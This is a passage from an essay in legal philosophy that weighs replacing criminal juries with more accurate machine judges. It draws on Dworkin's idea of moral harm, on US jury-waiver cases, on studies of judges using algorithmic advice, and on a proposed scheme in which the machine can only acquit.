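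But he also rejects the opposite view, that a state may design its trials simply by adding up costs and benefits. He imagines a "cost-efficient society" that does this but never convicts anyone it knows to be innocent. Its refusal to frame an innocent man, even when framing him would benefit everybody else, makes sense only if unjust punishment does a special kind of harm, which its calculations about trials leave out.

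Dworkin distinguishes the moral harm of an unjust punishment from bare harm, the suffering and loss that a punishment causes whether or not it is just. If a state executes a sick old man for a treason he did not commit, the bare harm may be small, because he had little life left. The moral harm is very great, and it exists even if nobody discovers the mistake.

Dworkin concludes that defendants have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, and a right to procedures that give it the same weight as the rest of the community's law does. The second right is more useful in practice, because people disagree about the proper weight, but a defendant can point to how her own community weighs that risk elsewhere in its law.

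The essay does not discuss machines, but it offers some support for keeping juries. Keeping them is not as bad as framing forty people, because officials who frame a man single him out and lie about him, whereas a general rule only exposes people to a risk. Dworkin thinks a majority may fairly choose how large that risk should be, provided it does not fall much more heavily on some distinct group.

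Juries may not meet that condition. The police arrest poor young men far more often than older professionals, and where a felony conviction bars people from serving, those who bear most of the risk are underrepresented on juries.

### When accuracy is cheap

States usually defend inaccurate trials by saying that better ones would cost too much. A more accurate machine would probably cost less than a jury, so states could not use that defence. Dworkin considers a rule of evidence that would make trials even slightly more accurate at no cost to the public. He writes that a court that refused to adopt it would show that it "valued the risk of injustice at almost nothing".

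A defender of juries can answer that replacing them would mean losing participation. But that loss alone, with no added financial reason to keep juries, would have to outweigh forty wrongful convictions. American states already let plea bargains replace most jury trials, partly because trials are expensive. A state that gives up juries to save money cannot consistently refuse to give them up to save innocent people. It could become consistent by paying for many more jury trials, which would also make its claims about the value of juries easier to believe.

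Dworkin's two rights also do not guarantee a jury of twelve human beings. He thinks the number twelve is largely an accident of history, but that cutting the jury to six in serious cases would violate a defendant's rights because it would greatly reduce her protection against injustice. A machine that convicted fewer innocent people would increase that protection.

At the end of the essay, Dworkin asks whether a hearing has any value apart from accuracy. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe had written that to be a person is "at least to be consulted about what is done with one". Dworkin replies that such phrases are conclusions without arguments. But he also imagines a state that punishes a man without trial for a crime that everyone is certain he committed. Dworkin still feels that the man has suffered an injustice, despite there being no risk of a mistake, though he leaves open what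 the injustice is.

Duff's view that a defendant must be able to answer to her fellow citizens is one way to fill that gap. If Duff is right, replacing juries also does moral harm, mostly to guilty people, whom the state would punish without letting them answer to their fellow citizens. A guilty man who has to answer to a machine may have a real complaint, but it would seem rather selfish to press it if keeping juries meant that an innocent woman served five years because of a jury's mistake.

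### Whose claim is it?

If the court owes a human judge to the defendant, the defendant should be able to decline one, and innocent people could protect themselves by choosing a more accurate machine. But a defendant may have to accept a jury, and the higher risk of wrongful conviction, if the court owes human judges to the community.

American law treats the jury as belonging to both the accused and the public. In *Patton v. United States* (1930), several men were on trial for conspiring to bribe a prohibition agent when a juror fell ill. Both sides agreed to continue with eleven jurors, who convicted the men. The men appealed, arguing that they had no power to give up the twelfth juror. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they did have that power, because the Constitution guarantees juries as a right of the accused and not as "part of the frame of government". But it also held that a waiver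 needs the consent of the prosecution and the court.

In *Singer v. United States* (1965), a man charged with cheating amateur songwriters asked to be tried by a judge alone, to save time. The judge was willing, but the prosecutors refused, and a jury convicted him. Singer argued that his right to a jury included a right to refuse one. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because being able to give up a right does not usually entitle a person to its opposite. For example, a defendant may waive a public trial but cannot insist on a secret one.

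By the same reasoning, being allowed to waive a human judge would not give a defendant the right to a machine. Prosecutors with a weak case might insist on a jury because it would be easier to mislead. A committee of the American College of Trial Lawyers has proposed ending the prosecution's veto over judge-only trials. According to U.S. Courts, the defendant would instead give the court written reasons for not wanting a jury. Under a similar rule for machine judges, a defendant would have a very good reason if she were innocent and the machine made fewer mistakes.

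Others take the requirement of consent as a sign that the public has an interest of its own. *The Communitarian Function of Courts-Martial Members* is one such account, and the law professor Laura Appleman argues that the people have a right to take part in criminal justice through the jury. A Wisconsin trial judge acted on a similar view when a man named Burks, who had shot a police officer, wanted to waive his jury. The state agreed, but the judge refused, reasoning that jurors bring the community's ethics and standards to the question of whether Burks had meant to kill (Wisconsin Court of Appeals, 2004). That reasoning fits this question poorly, because what Burks intended is a fact that community standards cannot change.

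A community can demand a lot from its members, including taxes and two weeks of jury service. But with the original figures, making a defendant accept a jury raises her risk of wrongful conviction from 1% to 5% so that other people can take part in judging her. That is too much to ask of an innocent person the state has already accused by mistake. If the difference in risk were one in 1,000, the community would have a better case for refusing to let her waive a jury.

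Lawyers who discuss machine judges outside the criminal courts often let the parties choose whether to use one. A lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) argues that no machine should make a judicial decision without the parties' fully informed consent. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that American arbitration law does not allow courts to enforce awards made by AI alone, and proposes a reform that would address informed consent.

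Meliniotis gives the parties less freedom. Two firms may settle on terms a machine has already recommended, because the agreement is their own decision, but a court should not enforce a promise to accept whatever the machine decides. This distinction would not work for criminal defendants. If they could see the machine's verdict before deciding whether to accept it, they would accept every acquittal and ask for a jury after every conviction, so guilty people would get two chances to go free.

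A learner who chooses a machine tutor needs nobody's consent, because only she gives anything up. If she is learning English, its speakers have no right to demand that she learn from one of them. The last speakers of a dying language might be sad to see her turn to a machine, but they too would have no right to demand that she learn from them, and could only invite her to visit.

Children, though, have this choice made for them. A ministry that replaces teachers to save on salaries gives up something that belongs to the pupils and keeps the money itself. No court would let a prosecutor waive the defendant's jury in the same way.

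### A person with a machine's advice

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that machine advice has so far changed judges' decisions very little, though many people hope that letting a machine advise and a person decide will avoid the choice between accuracy and human judgement. The first randomised trial in real courts tested the Public Safety Assessment on 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them.

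Algorithmic advice also had modest effects in the laboratory. In one experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm. Judges in Virginia often overrode a sentencing tool, and its influence fell over time. When they departed from its advice, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges were using such tools as a shortcut.

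This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that judges will simply obey algorithms, but most of the tools were basic scoring systems, and not very good ones. The pretrial tools give a defendant who will get into trouble before trial a higher score than one who will not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge can ignore a tool like that without losing much accuracy. Some judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they noticed relevant facts that it did not have.

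A very accurate machine would leave human judges fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose judges accept its verdict in seven trials out of ten and rely entirely on their own judgement in the other three. If they are as accurate as juries, and the hard cases are evenly spread, they will convict 7 innocent people in the first group and 15 in the second, for a total of 22, compared with 10 if the machine decided every trial. Unless the judges can tell when the machine is wrong, they can match the machine's total only by always accepting its verdict.

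A judge who always agrees with a machine may no longer be judging. Meliniotis describes a decline in which the decision-maker goes from author to editor to "mere publisher". Even a summary can start this decline, because the machine has already selected which facts matter before the judge has thought about the case. Meliniotis would therefore let machines help express only conclusions the judge has already reached. He also warns that judges who measure their work by its agreement with a machine will struggle to explain why anyone still needs them. A respondent to the German survey by Kieslich and colleagues similarly objected to "giving up more and more and allowing our abilities to atrophy".

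### A machine that can only acquit

A court can use the machine without changing the jurors' work. They hear the case and vote without knowing the machine's verdict. If they acquit, the defendant goes free. If they convict, the court runs the machine, and the conviction stands only if the machine's verdict is also guilty.

The machine would convict only 10 of the 1,000 innocent defendants, so at most 10 innocent people can go to prison. That is no worse than using the machine alone, and nobody goes to prison unless twelve citizens have found them guilty. The forty extra wrongful convictions arose because juries could convict without a check.

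The check also lets more guilty people go free. Suppose that juries acquit 900 of the 9,000 guilty defendants and the machine would acquit 90. The combined system would acquit between 900 and 990. It would save at least 40 more innocent people from conviction than juries alone, and acquit at most 90 more guilty ones. But it would acquit at least 810 more guilty people than the machine alone, and some of them will hurt somebody.

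So the jury's mistakes still harm other people, but the court no longer imprisons them for something they did not do. Courts already accept more wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions, which is why they require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A court should not punish someone whom the jury convicts and the machine would acquit. On the same figures, that group contains at least 40 innocent people and at most 90 guilty ones. At least three in ten are therefore innocent, which is too many for proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court that had the machine but didn't use it would just be choosing not to find out which convictions to doubt.

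Running the machine after the jury's verdict leaves jurors with a real decision to make. Running it first would spare innocent people a trial, but 8,910 guilty defendants and only 10 innocent ones would then reach a jury, and jurors who knew this could hardly presume that anyone was innocent. If it runs second, jurors may still convict more casually because they expect it to correct their mistakes, and a defendant it clears will know that twelve of his neighbours thought him guilty.

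This arrangement keeps the jurors' power to show mercy and to refuse to condemn, but they can no longer convict someone the machine would acquit. It works only where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. When two firms dispute a debt, a mistake in favour of one harms the other, so a machine that could only rule for the defendant would be unfair to everyone who sued.

### Attachment to the familiar

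Defenders of human judges may simply dislike change. Cox notes that people disagree about whether the dread of automated decisions is "knee-jerk or justified".

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias in 2006. If someone opposes a change in one direction, we should ask what she thinks of a change in the other. Suppose a defender of juries refuses to give up human judgement for the sake of accuracy. We can ask whether she would give up some accuracy for more human judgement, for instance by banning DNA evidence so that jurors had to rely on their impressions of the witnesses. If she rejects that as well, she must believe that today's courts have struck the best balance. That would be quite a coincidence, so she needs an explanation. She might say, for example, that a DNA laboratory supplies evidence and leaves the verdict to the jury.

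Another test is to reverse which system is familiar. Suppose machines have tried every case in a country for two hundred years, and a reformer proposes juries, admitting that forty more innocent people will go to prison each year. She would probably lose a vote. Now suppose she proposes instead that twelve citizens hear the case of everyone the machine finds guilty, and that nobody go to prison unless those citizens agree. This would send no additional innocent people to prison, and people who had never seen a jury might well want it.

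A preference that people still hold after this change of starting point is probably more than attachment to the familiar. The wish to let juries convict people whom the machine would acquit seems to fail this test, but the wish for someone to hear a person before the state punishes her has a fair chance of passing. The test gives only weak evidence, because the people imagining that country did not grow up in it.

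Spain brought back juries in 1995, and in 2009 Japan began to seat ordinary citizens beside professional judges in serious criminal cases, more than sixty years after suspending its earlier jury system. Neither country had to give up a more accurate machine, and many Japanese people were reluctant to serve. But habit cannot explain why these countries adopted lay judging, because most of their citizens had never known it.

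Attachment to the familiar can also be reasonable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something better. A town may keep its medieval bridge even though a concrete one would carry more traffic. But if people fell through the bridge every year, the town would have to close it or put a safety net underneath.
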